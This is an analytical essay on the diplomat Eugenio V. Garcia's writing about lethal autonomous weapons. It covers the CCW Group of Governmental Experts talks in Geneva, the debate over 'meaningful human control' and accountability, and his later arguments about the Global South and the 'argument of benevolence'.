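# Eugenio V. Garcia on autonomous weapons, the Geneva talks and human control

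## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and Garcia's position in 2019

Eugenio V. Garcia is a Brazilian diplomat and historian of international relations who writes about artificial intelligence and war. One of his subjects is lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS): weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Garcia (2019), in *AI & Global Governance: When Autonomous Weapons Meet Diplomacy*, a short essay for the United Nations University, explained to general readers a set of talks that governments had been holding in Geneva since 2014. After five years those governments still disagreed about what the weapons were and whether they needed any new law. (Denise Garcia, a scholar who writes on the same weapons, is a different person.)

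### Weapons, people and the law

Military writers usually sort these weapons by where a person stands in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack.

With a human in the loop, a person picks the target and the weapon attacks only that target. The Reaper drone is the familiar example. In a 2012 answer to parliament, which the campaign group Article 36 reprinted in *Killer Robots* (2013), the British government said that every use of a Reaper's weapons depended on commands from its flight crew. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) also counts "fire and forget" weapons in this class, because a person chooses the target before the weapon acts on its own.

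With a human on the loop, the weapon finds and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Watts told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that once the crew has switched the gun to automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires without immediate human supervision. The crew can still turn it off, but a missile may leave them only seconds to do so. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) warned that people supervising weapons in this way need enough time and a working means to intervene, and that even then they tend to trust the machine too much or lose track of what is happening.

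When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the particular attack. The US Defense Department uses this idea to define LAWS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). An example is the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old flying munition that circles over an area and dives onto any enemy radar it detects. The labels are rough, and an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks suggested dropping them because talk of a loop falsely implies that someone is watching all the time.

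Governments in Geneva agree that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons. Most of the argument concerns three IHL rules. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps a commander must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a different hour or weapon, or calling off the attack when circumstances change.

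A Harpy can recognise a radar signal, but it also matters whether the radar is worth hitting when it stands next to a school. Article 36 argued that no one can say in advance when such a strike would be justified, because the legal rule requires a moral judgement. France and the United States have answered that autonomous systems might in some circumstances respect the law better than soldiers do. Soldiers commit war crimes, and on this view a machine should be judged by whether it does worse than a person would in the same place.

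### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an October 1980 treaty against weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The UN disarmament office's page *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* listed 126 parties in July 2023, and there are now 128. The main treaty contains general provisions, and five annexed protocols contain the bans and restrictions. The protocols cover fragments invisible to X-rays, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions left unexploded after a war. The laser protocol is the obvious precedent for a ban on LAWS because states adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon.

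Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) allows any party to propose an additional protocol. The UN Secretary-General passes the proposal to the other parties and, if a majority of at least eighteen agree, calls a conference open to all states. A protocol adopted by the conference enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and binds only the states that accept it.

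On paper, then, a majority can start the process, and the word "consensus" does not appear in the treaty's eleven articles. In practice, however, the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, thought this was a large part of the CCW's appeal to governments. In the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), Kane contrasted the CCW with the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. She predicted that states opposed to a treaty on autonomous weapons would fight any move to the Assembly because they would lose the protection of consensus.

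The rule has some merit. Four researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, point out that an agreement without the large military powers would have limited effect, and the CCW is one of the few places where those powers still discuss arms control. But the rule also allows a state that doesn't want an agreement to attend every meeting and prevent one.

### Five years of talks

France chaired the first informal meeting, which lasted four days in May 2014. Few governments had a policy on the subject yet. Germany chaired the next two, in April 2015 and April 2016, and attendance grew from 87 states to 95, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), a participant's account. At the 2015 meeting no state admitted to pursuing fully autonomous weapons, though Israel and the United States said they were keeping the option open. The 2016 meeting recommended a formal Group of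 Governmental Experts (GGE), and the CCW's review conference set one up that December.

The GGE's first session was due to open in April 2017, but the UN cancelled it because the parties had not paid their dues. Kane wrote in a Carnegie Council paper that Brazil, in arrears since 2010, was apparently the most to blame. The group first met on 13–17 November 2017 under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, who wanted it to understand the problem properly before discussing solutions. It met twice in 2018 and again in March 2019. ICT4Peace (2019), a foundation that sent observers, counted the March session as the seventh CCW meeting on LAWS since 2014. The number of states calling for a ban rose from 14 in 2016 to 26 in April 2018 and 29 in August 2019. China joined them in 2018, but supported a ban only on use, which would leave states free to develop the weapons.

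Delegates spent much of the talks on definitions. France proposed a very narrow one, under which a LAWS has no communication or control link with the chain of command, adapts to its surroundings and may learn as it operates. France said that no such weapon existed and that a ban would be premature. The ICRC preferred a broad working definition based only on whether a weapon performs the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking a target without human intervention. A treaty using the ICRC's definition would apply to existing weapons, plausibly including the Harpy, whereas one using France's would apply only to future weapons.

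States divided in the same way over scope. At the 2017 session, a French brigadier advised the group to consider only future technology, and Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland objected, according to *Losing control*, Acheson's (2017) report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Brazil and Ireland also disliked the word "lethal", since IHL protects buildings as well as people. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, written by a participant sceptical of a ban, had described earlier complaints of this sort as tactical, because dropping "lethal" would extend the discussion to police weapons and so involve human rights bodies, where a ban might fare better than in the CCW.

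By 2019 most delegations had settled on discussing the critical functions and accepted that autonomy comes in degrees. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* how Russia then insisted, at a late-night session that August, that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons.

Positions on the outcome had also changed little. Many states wanted a treaty or protocol that would be legally binding on those that joined it. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which could lead to a code of conduct. Portugal suggested compiling the law that already applied. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States held that existing international humanitarian law was enough.

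### "Meaningful human control"

People had called for human control over autonomous weapons before 2013, but it was Article 36 that established the phrase "meaningful human control" in the debate. The group is named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the minister's own department had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal.

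Article 36 replied the following month that a bare promise of human control excludes very little, because somebody always sets the terms of a mission. For control to be meaningful, it said, the operator of each individual attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects of the attack, and a person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for the result.

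That last condition soon dropped out of general use. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were repeating the phrase without saying what the control was over: the weapon system, its critical functions, or the single attack. Control over one does not guarantee control over another. A Phalanx crew, for example, can switch its gun on and off but does not control individual shots. In his essay, Garcia refers to control over critical functions.

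Several governments objected to the phrase "meaningful human control". France found it vague and contradictory, since a weapon under meaningful control would not be autonomous by France's definition. Australia said that "control" could have conflicting meanings. Russia saw no agreed criteria for it. The United States wanted "appropriate levels of human judgment", wording from its 2012 directive that is about as vague.

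Campaigners suspected a simpler motive. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, argued that the objectors were already developing these weapons and wanted to keep the central idea out of the talks. Acheson is an advocate, and the vagueness was real. But France's position was odd, because its own armed forces minister had said that year that France would not leave life and death to a machine that escaped "any form of human control".

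### August 2019

The dispute peaked at the GGE's session of 20–21 August 2019. At the United States' insistence, the final report replaced the stand-alone term "human control" with "human–machine interaction". Acheson lists France, Russia and the United Kingdom as objectors too. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore the term, but the consensus rule prevented them.

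The group agreed on eleven guiding principles, ten of which dated from 2018, when they were still only "possible" principles. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to LAWS, humans remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and a responsible chain of human command must govern the weapons' use. States should review new weapons for legality, assess their risks, and guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation. They should also consider whether the technology could help armies obey the law, and avoid describing machines as if they were people or interfering with peaceful uses. In another principle, the group called the CCW an appropriate framework for the whole subject.

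Under the new principle, (c), human–machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law, and its quality and extent depend on the context and the weapon. It sets no minimum level of interaction. The principles impose no legal obligations, and the group affirmed them without prejudice to later discussions. The CCW parties endorsed them that November.

Garcia's essay is dated 21 August 2019, the last official day of the session. That day's meeting ran until 03:08 the next morning, and Reaching Critical Will's archive, *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, holds draft final reports dated 22 August. When the meeting closed, it was still the evening of the 21st in New York, where Garcia worked, so the dates alone do not establish whether the essay came before or after the outcome. It is best read as an account of the talks before their 2019 outcome, because it mentions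 neither the eleven principles nor the fight over "human control", and describes high expectations that the group will deliver.

In 2019, Garcia was senior adviser and team leader on peace and security, humanitarian and legal affairs in the office of the President of the UN General Assembly. He had previously been a career diplomat in Brazil's foreign ministry, and he holds a doctorate in the history of international relations from the University of Brasilia. Nothing shows that he negotiated in Geneva. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) includes eleven people for Brazil across the March and August sessions, but he is not among them or the UN's own representatives.

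He published the essay as his own opinion, with the usual notice that it did not necessarily reflect the views of the university's Centre for Policy Research, the university or its partners. He did not claim to speak for Brazil in it either, although their positions were close on some points. Brazil's delegation had told the GGE that March that LAWS could dilute the very concept of accountability, and Garcia too objected to shifting responsibility from states to machines.

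## What Garcia argued in 2019 about human control, accountability and the talks

Garcia's essay is about a thousand words long, so most of its arguments take only a sentence or two. He made nearly all of them at greater length in *Inteligência artificial, paz e segurança* (2019), a Portuguese-language article for a Brazilian foreign policy journal. He consulted that article's online sources in July and August 2018, so much of the reasoning was probably a year old when the essay appeared.

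### Advantages and dangers

Garcia acknowledges that autonomous weapons "promise gains in efficiency, economy, and tactical superiority". They could work in places that people cannot easily reach or survive, and reduce casualties by taking on missions too dangerous for soldiers. They tend to cost less. He also reports the argument that such systems could defuse bombs, clear minefields, carry out difficult rescues and enter caves. Those jobs make a weak case for autonomous weapons, because an unarmed robot could do nearly all of them. Garcia's example of low cost is hundreds of small drones carrying explosives, which he warns "may prove extremely difficult to stop".

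The Portuguese article lists machines that armed forces were already building or using. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot could in theory fire automatically, and Israel had used its Iron Dome system against short-range rockets many times. But the American ship Sea Hunter, which tracks submarines, carried no weapons, and the X-47B combat aircraft was a prototype that might carry them later. Russia was training a humanoid robot for a space mission, and the robot could shoot with both hands. Garcia cautions that automation does not necessarily mean full autonomy.

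Garcia warns that machines break down and programmers make mistakes, and that either can be disastrous in combat. Enemies can hack a weapon, and terrorists or groups that persecute minorities might get hold of one. These risks are not unique to autonomous weapons, since a hacker can also attack a remotely piloted drone. Two other problems he raises have more to do with autonomy. A weapon that strictly follows its programming cannot adapt when circumstances change, while one that learns may adapt, but "it will be very hard to predict" what it will do. He discusses both problems in one paragraph but does not mention there that solving the first may worsen the second. He also says that algorithms have often reached conclusions their creators did not foresee, but gives no example from a weapon.

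Speed adds to the danger. A machine that reacts to a false alarm in a fraction of a second could start a fight neither side wanted before any officer has time to question the alarm.

Garcia also doubts that machines could apply the law of armed conflict. He writes that they "would hardly grasp the context" and that judgements about proportionality, distinction or necessity usually involve a broader political judgement. This argument is more convincing for proportionality than for distinction. Telling a tank from an ambulance depends partly on recognition, which machines may get better at, and the Portuguese article says only that they will probably not manage to tell fighters from civilians in every situation. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is harder to automate because it requires the moral judgement that Article 36 had stressed.

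In the longer term, Garcia fears an arms race, "indiscriminate proliferation" and finally the loss of human control over the use of force, which he considers the most threatening long-term risk. Even if robots spared civilians, he thinks that handing them "the moral burden of war" would be a serious renunciation and would make governments readier to fight. According to the Portuguese article, this is because the moral pain of killing leads people to question a war, makes it politically harder to wage and restrains excesses. Saving soldiers' lives, which Garcia counts as an advantage, could also make governments readier to fight, since a government that expects few of its soldiers to die has less to justify to its public. He expects developing countries and poor regions to suffer most, given where and how people now fight wars.

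Garcia offers no historical evidence that autonomous weapons would make war more likely. But according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), delegations had raised nearly all the same risks a year earlier, including arms races, hacking, terrorist use and a lower threshold for using force.

### When the commander changes the order

Garcia asks how an operator could recall such weapons if "the commander wishes to abort an attack". He does not work through a case, but a hypothetical one illustrates the problem.

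An army sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers of a particular model. The drone has fuel for two hours. After forty minutes, friendly troops capture the launchers and begin to drive them away. The launchers still match the target description in the drone's program. The commander orders the attack stopped.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends a picture of each launcher to an operator and fires only if the operator approves. The commander calls the operator, who refuses approval. If the enemy jams the radio link, the troops in the launchers are still safe, because the drone cannot fire without approval. The commander's order can come too late only if the missile is already in the air.

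With a human on the loop, the drone fires unless a supervisor stops it. Suppose it gives ten seconds' warning and the commander's order takes thirty seconds to reach the supervisor. If the drone finds a launcher a minute after the commander gives the order, the supervisor already has the order and stops the attack. If the drone finds one after five seconds, it fires before the order arrives, and the supervisor has seen no reason to intervene. Jamming removes the supervisor's veto unless the designers made the drone hold fire whenever it loses contact.

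With humans out of the loop, nobody watches the individual attacks, and the commander can end the mission only if the designers included a recall signal. Even then, the commander doesn't know how close the drone is to firing. Without a recall signal, the drone may go on searching for another eighty minutes, and the commander, who knows that the attack would be a mistake, can only try to warn the troops.

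Garcia says that cancelling a mission would "possibly" depend on a human in the loop. He is right to hedge, because a supervisor on the loop can also cancel an attack, and so can a commander with only a recall signal, provided that the link works and the order arrives in time. He is more exact in the Portuguese article, where he says that respect for IHL would require enough human control and supervision for people to be able to intervene after activating the weapon.

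The GGE had discussed this in 2018. Its chair drew a diagram of the points in a weapon's life at which people deal with it, including "use and abort". But in the United Nations report, the group concluded only that human responsibility "could extend to intervention" in a weapon's operation, as far as this was possible or feasible.

The facts behind an order have much longer to change during a two-hour search than during an artillery shell's flight. Armies accept that nobody can recall a shell either, but it lands soon after the gunner fires it, when those facts are probably still true.

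Keeping a person in the loop may also become harder. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), predicted that combat would become too fast for human decisions, above all in the air, and that enemies would attack the radio links that oversight depends on. Once one country could fight without human oversight, he argued, the others would have a powerful incentive to do the same. Even a person who approves every shot may rely on a computer to identify the target, as a pilot does when a display marks each aircraft as friend or foe.

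### Who answers for the machine

Garcia makes three claims about accountability. His legal claim is that states' responsibility for their obligations "must not be transferred to inanimate beings". He also says that robots "are not moral agents" and lack compassion, empathy and intuition. Finally, he argues that an algorithm alone should not make decisions about life and death, a moral rule he links to the right to life.

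The legal claim was hardly controversial, since the GGE's 2018 principles already included it. But the moral rule does not follow from it, because a state could accept full liability for everything its weapons do and still let them choose their targets. The rule depends on the claim about moral agency and on the idea that whoever decides to kill should be able to understand what killing means. Even then, the rule would allow a lot, because it only prevents algorithms from deciding "alone". An algorithm could still pick a target if a tired operator approved it after two seconds.

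In the Portuguese article, Garcia asks whether the commander, the operator or the manufacturer must answer for an autonomous weapon that breaks the laws of war. He leaves this question out of the essay. He calls this problem the "accountability gap" and does not say how to close it. Philosophers usually call it the responsibility gap, and much of their debate responds to Sparrow's paper.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it, and that killing people when nobody can answer for it treats them "like vermin".

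Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to act in ways that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that go astray, because the officer accepted that risk. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commanding officer did not control the choice, and punishment would be unfair. Sparrow thinks that the machine itself cannot be held responsible either, because punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and no machine will be able to suffer in the foreseeable future.

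He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but cannot bear full moral responsibility for what they do. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, but does not apply this to the weapons of 2007, which he thought similar enough to artillery for the usual rules to work.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command can solve the problem, because responsibility in an army is already spread over many people. This seems plausible if the drone with no recall signal destroys a captured launcher and kills the troops inside. The commander tried to stop the attack, so punishing the commander alone would be as unfair as Sparrow says. But somebody bought a drone that nobody could recall, and somebody approved it for a two-hour search in a valley where the situation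 could change in minutes. An inquiry can examine those decisions like any others.

The reply is less convincing for Sparrow's own case if everyone took proper care and the machine still did something nobody could have foreseen, because each person's share of the blame might be very small. An army could appoint an officer who agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does. The officer's consent would deal with the unfairness of blaming them, but the families of the dead might reasonably call the arrangement a formality.

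Michael Robillard was blunter, writing in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017) that there are "no killer robots, just us". Garcia is closer to Robillard and Schulzke than to Sparrow, because he treats responsibility as something people must keep rather than something autonomy might destroy. But he writes mainly about states, which can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even when no individual is guilty of a crime. His legal rule could therefore hold even if Sparrow's responsibility gap remained.

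### The Geneva group and where it might end up

Garcia takes a fairly bleak view of the GGE. He writes that progress "has been slow so far" and that a "clear roadmap for negotiations is still missing". States disagree about definitions, methods, the scope of any negotiation and how far prohibitions should go. Advanced military powers "remain circumspect" about severe restrictions. In the Portuguese article he had called them cautious, "to say the least". He also reports that states agree that autonomous weapons must comply with the law of armed conflict and that the talks should not hold back civilian AI. He adds that most countries want meaningful human control.

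The previous summer's session supports his account. ICT4Peace (2018) reported that it overran by eight hours, until 1:10 on a Saturday morning. Many states had called for a legally binding instrument or a political declaration, but the group rejected both and kept its existing mandate. The agreement on IHL was also weaker than it sounds, because opponents of new rules relied on it too.

Garcia saw several possible outcomes. The group could "just continue deliberations" and postpone any commitment, as it had in 2018. All or some of the states could issue a political declaration, as France and Germany had proposed. By April 2018, Belgium, Bulgaria and Luxembourg supported that idea, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*. The states could adopt a code of conduct, which Spain had suggested as a companion to the declaration. Or they could agree on a mandate to "negotiate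 in earnest", which might lead to a legally binding instrument.

Delegates already had all of these options in front of them. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists a 2018 working paper in which Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a negotiating mandate. The GGE's 2018 report describes a proposed instrument "to ensure human control over the critical functions" of LAWS, and Garcia uses almost the same words but adds "meaningful". According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), the group also considered better implementation of existing law when it discussed its options on 27 March 2019. Garcia leaves that option out, although it was the natural choice for states that wanted no new rules.

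He also leaves out two possibilities he had raised in the Portuguese article. If the CCW reached deadlock, people might demand that other forums take over the subject. Alternatively, the leading military powers might develop the weapons first and then support a treaty that kept them from everyone else. His model for this was the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers and restricted the other states.

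### A moratorium, a ban and the example of chemical weapons

In the essay, Garcia presents a moratorium and a ban as other people's proposals and does not choose between them. He writes that "some claim" a moratorium would be better than an immediate ban, because states could pause and see how the technology develops. Many civil society organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, want the ban. Garcia was also less optimistic than the campaigners about a treaty. In August 2018, days before the GGE decided to carry on as before, they had written in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 6* of an apparent "convergence on the urgent need for a new ban treaty".

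In the Portuguese article, Garcia gives reasons to hesitate over a moratorium or a ban. He asks who could guarantee that a moratorium would stop secret military research. The scope of a ban is also unclear. It might cover only weapons with humans out of the loop, or existing weapons too. It might exempt defensive weapons, though these are often hard to identify. It might apply only to weapons that target people, not to those that target equipment. A ban would also be hard to verify because phones, cars and virtual-reality headsets use similar software.

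Garcia argues that "political positions are not immutable" and gives chemical weapons as an example. Armies once used them, but they are now "stigmatized and condemned by the international community". The Portuguese article describes chemical attacks in the First World War, Vietnam and the Iran–Iraq War, followed by a 1993 convention that has 193 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and an organisation in The Hague to oversee it. Garcia attributes the change to new world conditions and to the military powers reassessing their own interests.

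That supports his modest claim about political positions, but it is not much of a guide to autonomous weapons. The convention came seventy-five years after the end of the First World War, by which time governments had ample experience of what gas does to people. Inspectors can also test for a chemical agent, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software.

The pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers is a closer match. Garcia notes that it did not cover medical and other civilian lasers. But he admits that an autonomous weapon is less an identifiable weapon than a process that can take almost any form, which makes it much harder to ban than one kind of laser. He also mentions the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and asks whether autonomous weapons might follow the same path, from an arms race to a ban on weapons that already exist, and whether that would be desirable.

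### Whether he wanted a treaty

Garcia wants rules of some kind. He urges governments to act before the situation becomes unmanageable, and asks whether people can ever be safe if machines use lethal force without human control. He presents a binding instrument more favorably than the other outcomes he lists. It comes last, and it is the only one whose purpose he describes as protecting human control.

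Garcia never says that states should conclude a binding treaty. He writes that meetings "may be conducive to" a binding instrument, and elsewhere favours regulations "if needed". In the Portuguese article he goes slightly further, calling a freely negotiated multilateral framework, valid for all states, desirable. But a framework need not be a treaty, and a state that negotiates freely can refuse. The article also reports that Brazil wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument as soon as possible, without ruling out intermediate steps, but Garcia does not say whether he agrees. He was on loan from the Brazilian foreign ministry at the time, which may explain the careful wording. This suggests a mild preference for binding rules. He is explicit in demanding participation, writing that "It is crucial for all states to engage in this conversation".

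He is also vague about what a treaty would require. He uses the phrase "meaningful human control" twice in the essay without defining it. He does not say how much an operator must know about a target, how much time a supervisor needs, or whether it is enough for a person to approve a whole mission. His question about aborting an attack is the closest he comes to a test, since it implies that people must be able to stop a weapon after launching it. The drone that fires after a ten-second warning might pass that test but would fail Article 36's, because no person takes a positive action to start the attack.

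Many governments used the phrase just as loosely. Ramos-Zaga (2025), in *Insuficiencia estructural del control humano significativo en armas autónomas*, argues that its vagueness first made it politically acceptable and later became an obstacle, because states with very different strategies could each interpret it differently.

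## Garcia's later writing, from 2021 to 2025

Garcia returned to autonomous weapons in *Killed by algorithms*, an essay for the strategic studies group Beyond the Horizon. He wrote it in Conakry, Guinea, and its newest source is from 29 March 2021. By 2022, when the group published his *Too many concepts, too much confusion*, he was deputy consul general in San Francisco, so he must have written the weapons essay between those dates. The contact address beneath *Killed by algorithms* is the one he used for a journal article in 2025, so its author is the diplomat, not Denise Garcia.

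Garcia opens this essay much as he did in 2019, with the great powers' competition for technology, but quickly adds that the serious consequences will come sooner in the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. He does not mention the Geneva talks or use the phrase "meaningful human control".

### Who would face the weapons first

Garcia predicts that armies will probably first use LAWS in developing countries, "as a proving ground". He says many studies deal with rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, but a war between great powers seems distant to him. He expects the weapons to be used in civil wars, proxy wars and campaigns against insurgents, far from the countries that paid for them.

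His reasoning starts with special forces, which will be among the first units to get AI and often work covertly in unstable regions, outside the traditional rules of engagement. A government that sends machines also risks few of its own people, and the country it attacks cannot deter it. Garcia thinks few developing countries could catch up. He contrasts AI weapons with nuclear weapons, which are so destructive that governments hesitate to use them. He expects commanders to be tempted to use AI weapons, because they would have one for every occasion and could plead military necessity. At worst, he fears a gap between countries as wide as the one between the European empires and their colonies.

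Garcia repeats his 2019 warning that extremists may get hold of the weapons, which fits badly with the rest of his argument, because if extremists can get them, so can a poor country's army. Both fears could be justified for different weapons, since a small explosive drone costs far less than an autonomous fighter aircraft, but he does not distinguish between such weapons.

Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as a LAWS. Under the ICRC's broad definition, it was already out of date when he made it, because rich countries' warships had carried guns like the Phalanx for decades. Under France's narrow definition, perhaps no army has ever used a LAWS. The forecast is more interesting for weapons that fall between these definitions, such as a drone that hunts for vehicles or people on land.

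Libya is the best-known candidate. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts reported to the Security Council on fighting there in 2020, when the Tripoli government's forces, supported by Turkey, pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes the panel's key statement that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

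That sentence describes what the drone could do. The panel did not show that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in any particular attack, or identify anyone killed by one. The manufacturer's chief executive said afterwards that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) rightly said only that autonomous weapons "may have killed human beings for the first time ever".

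Even if they did, the fighting in Libya came before Garcia's essay, so it does not confirm a prediction. The essay does not mention it. The fighting fits his picture of a proxy war in a developing country, but it fits less well with his idea of who would have the weapons, since the drones came from Turkey and helped one side in a civil war.

Ukraine further complicates the forecast. Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, within a year of the essay's newest source, and started an intense war between two industrial states in Europe. In October 2023, the magazine New Scientist reported that drones made by the Ukrainian company Saker had attacked Russian targets on a small scale without a human operator. The claim came from Saker, which had a commercial interest in it. A photo caption in Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes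 the battlefield robots in Ukraine as "firmly under human control". Both accounts could be true, since the two armies use many machines and only a few may have attacked on their own.

Jamming explains much of the interest in autonomy in Ukraine, where a drone that can finish its attack after losing its radio link is far more useful than one that can't. Garcia had expected a strong army to use autonomous weapons in a remote war to spare its own soldiers, but Ukraine is the weaker side and is defending its own territory.

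The people under attack in Gaza are closer to those Garcia had in mind, but the technology is different. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts checked each target. By both accounts a person approved the attack, so Lavender is not a LAWS, but twenty seconds is too short for an officer to get what Article 36 meant by adequate information.

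Sudan is harder to judge because, although both sides in the civil war that began in 2023 have used foreign drones, news of a drone strike does not reveal whether a person picked the target. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, two AI researchers in Montreal, write in *The implicated scientist* (2026) that weapons using AI have "recently been involved in mass killings and destruction at scale". Such weapons are a much wider category than LAWS, because a weapon can use AI to steer or to recognise a tank and still need a person's order to attack. The record up to 2026 therefore supports Garcia's concern for people living under other countries' drones better than it supports his forecast about autonomous ones.

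### The argument of benevolence

Garcia's other main claim is about what he calls "the argument of benevolence" for autonomous weapons. Its supporters say these weapons would spare civilians because machines are more precise than soldiers and feel no fear, fatigue or desire for revenge.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the most careful case that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He starts from a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He argues that a machine would only have to do better than that. It would not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had confirmed the target, where a frightened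 soldier might shoot first. Stress would not lead it to ignore evidence that contradicted its expectations.

Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the army's own orders, and blocks any that breaks them. He did not claim that existing robots were good enough. He wanted robots to work beside soldiers on narrow tasks such as clearing buildings, and later supported a moratorium until the robots could meet his standard.

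The argument was still current when Garcia wrote. The aerospace engineer Alan Wagner discussed it with the journalist Robert (2021) in *Can we justify the rise in military robots?* and thought that accidents would raise serious questions of liability.

Garcia doubts the machines would perform so well. An enemy could trick them into hitting the wrong target, and biased algorithms could mistake innocent people for fighters. He is also less cautious than in 2019, mentioning "serious doubts" but then saying flatly that the machines "would not be able to distinguish between combatants and non-combatants". He offers no test results, and better AI could prove him wrong. Arkin's governor has a related weakness, however, because it can forbid an attack on a hospital only if the machine has recognised the building as a hospital.

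Garcia's better reply is that it is one-sided to say an autonomous weapon "reduces risk." Before an attack, a commander decides how much danger to the attacking force is acceptable. If nobody on that side can die, Garcia says, the only deaths left to count are those of civilians, which the attacker has already judged justified. People in the target country may also hear the claim as an excuse for intervention. Garcia writes "Ask the targets" at the end of the essay, in answer to the question of whether autonomous weapons reduce risks.

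Garcia's reply does not fully answer Arkin's argument, which was about danger to civilians. Arkin's robot would accept more risk than a soldier does so that civilians could face less. The reply counters Arkin only when combined with Garcia's claim that governments will use force more readily when their own troops are safe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government using soldiers carries out 100 raids a year, each killing two civilians on average. With autonomous weapons, each raid kills one civilian on average, but the government carries out 300 raids because its soldiers are safe. Civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300 a year. Halving the deaths per attack saves lives only if the number of attacks less than doubles.

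Nobody knows what the real numbers would be, and Garcia does not estimate them. Remotely piloted drones have already removed most of the danger to the attacker's crews, so autonomy might add few attacks by reducing that danger further. But an army would also no longer need a trained pilot for every drone, and the supply of pilots limits how many drones it can fly at once.

Garcia also raises an objection that better engineering could not resolve. He writes that even if AI one day became a full moral agent, leaving the decision to it would still transfer a person's moral judgement to something outside that person. This is a stronger position than his 2019 one, which relied on the claim that robots are not moral agents. It may be too strong, because a general who leaves a decision to a lieutenant also hands it to someone else, and armies could not function without such delegation.

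### The Global South in the weapons talks

In 2022 Garcia posted a longer paper, *The Technological Leap of AI and the Global South*. Geiß and Lahmann (2024) later published it as the last chapter of their edited volume, the *Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*. *Existe um direito do Estado à segurança?*, by two Brazilian law students, Zaidan and Cunha (2022), draws heavily on Garcia's paper and shows that he had gone back to the Geneva talks.

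He explains there that many countries lack experts of their own and so negotiate in blocs such as the Non-Aligned Movement. Benin, presenting the African Group's position, had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and a legally binding instrument. Garcia also describes a roadmap that Brazil had submitted to the GGE. He reports that most of the 97 countries whose positions Human Rights Watch had surveyed were worried about removing human control, but only 30 had called for a full ban. According to Zaidan and Cunha, Garcia says that all 30 were from the Global South, but the list included Austria and the Holy See, so either he or they slightly overstated the point.

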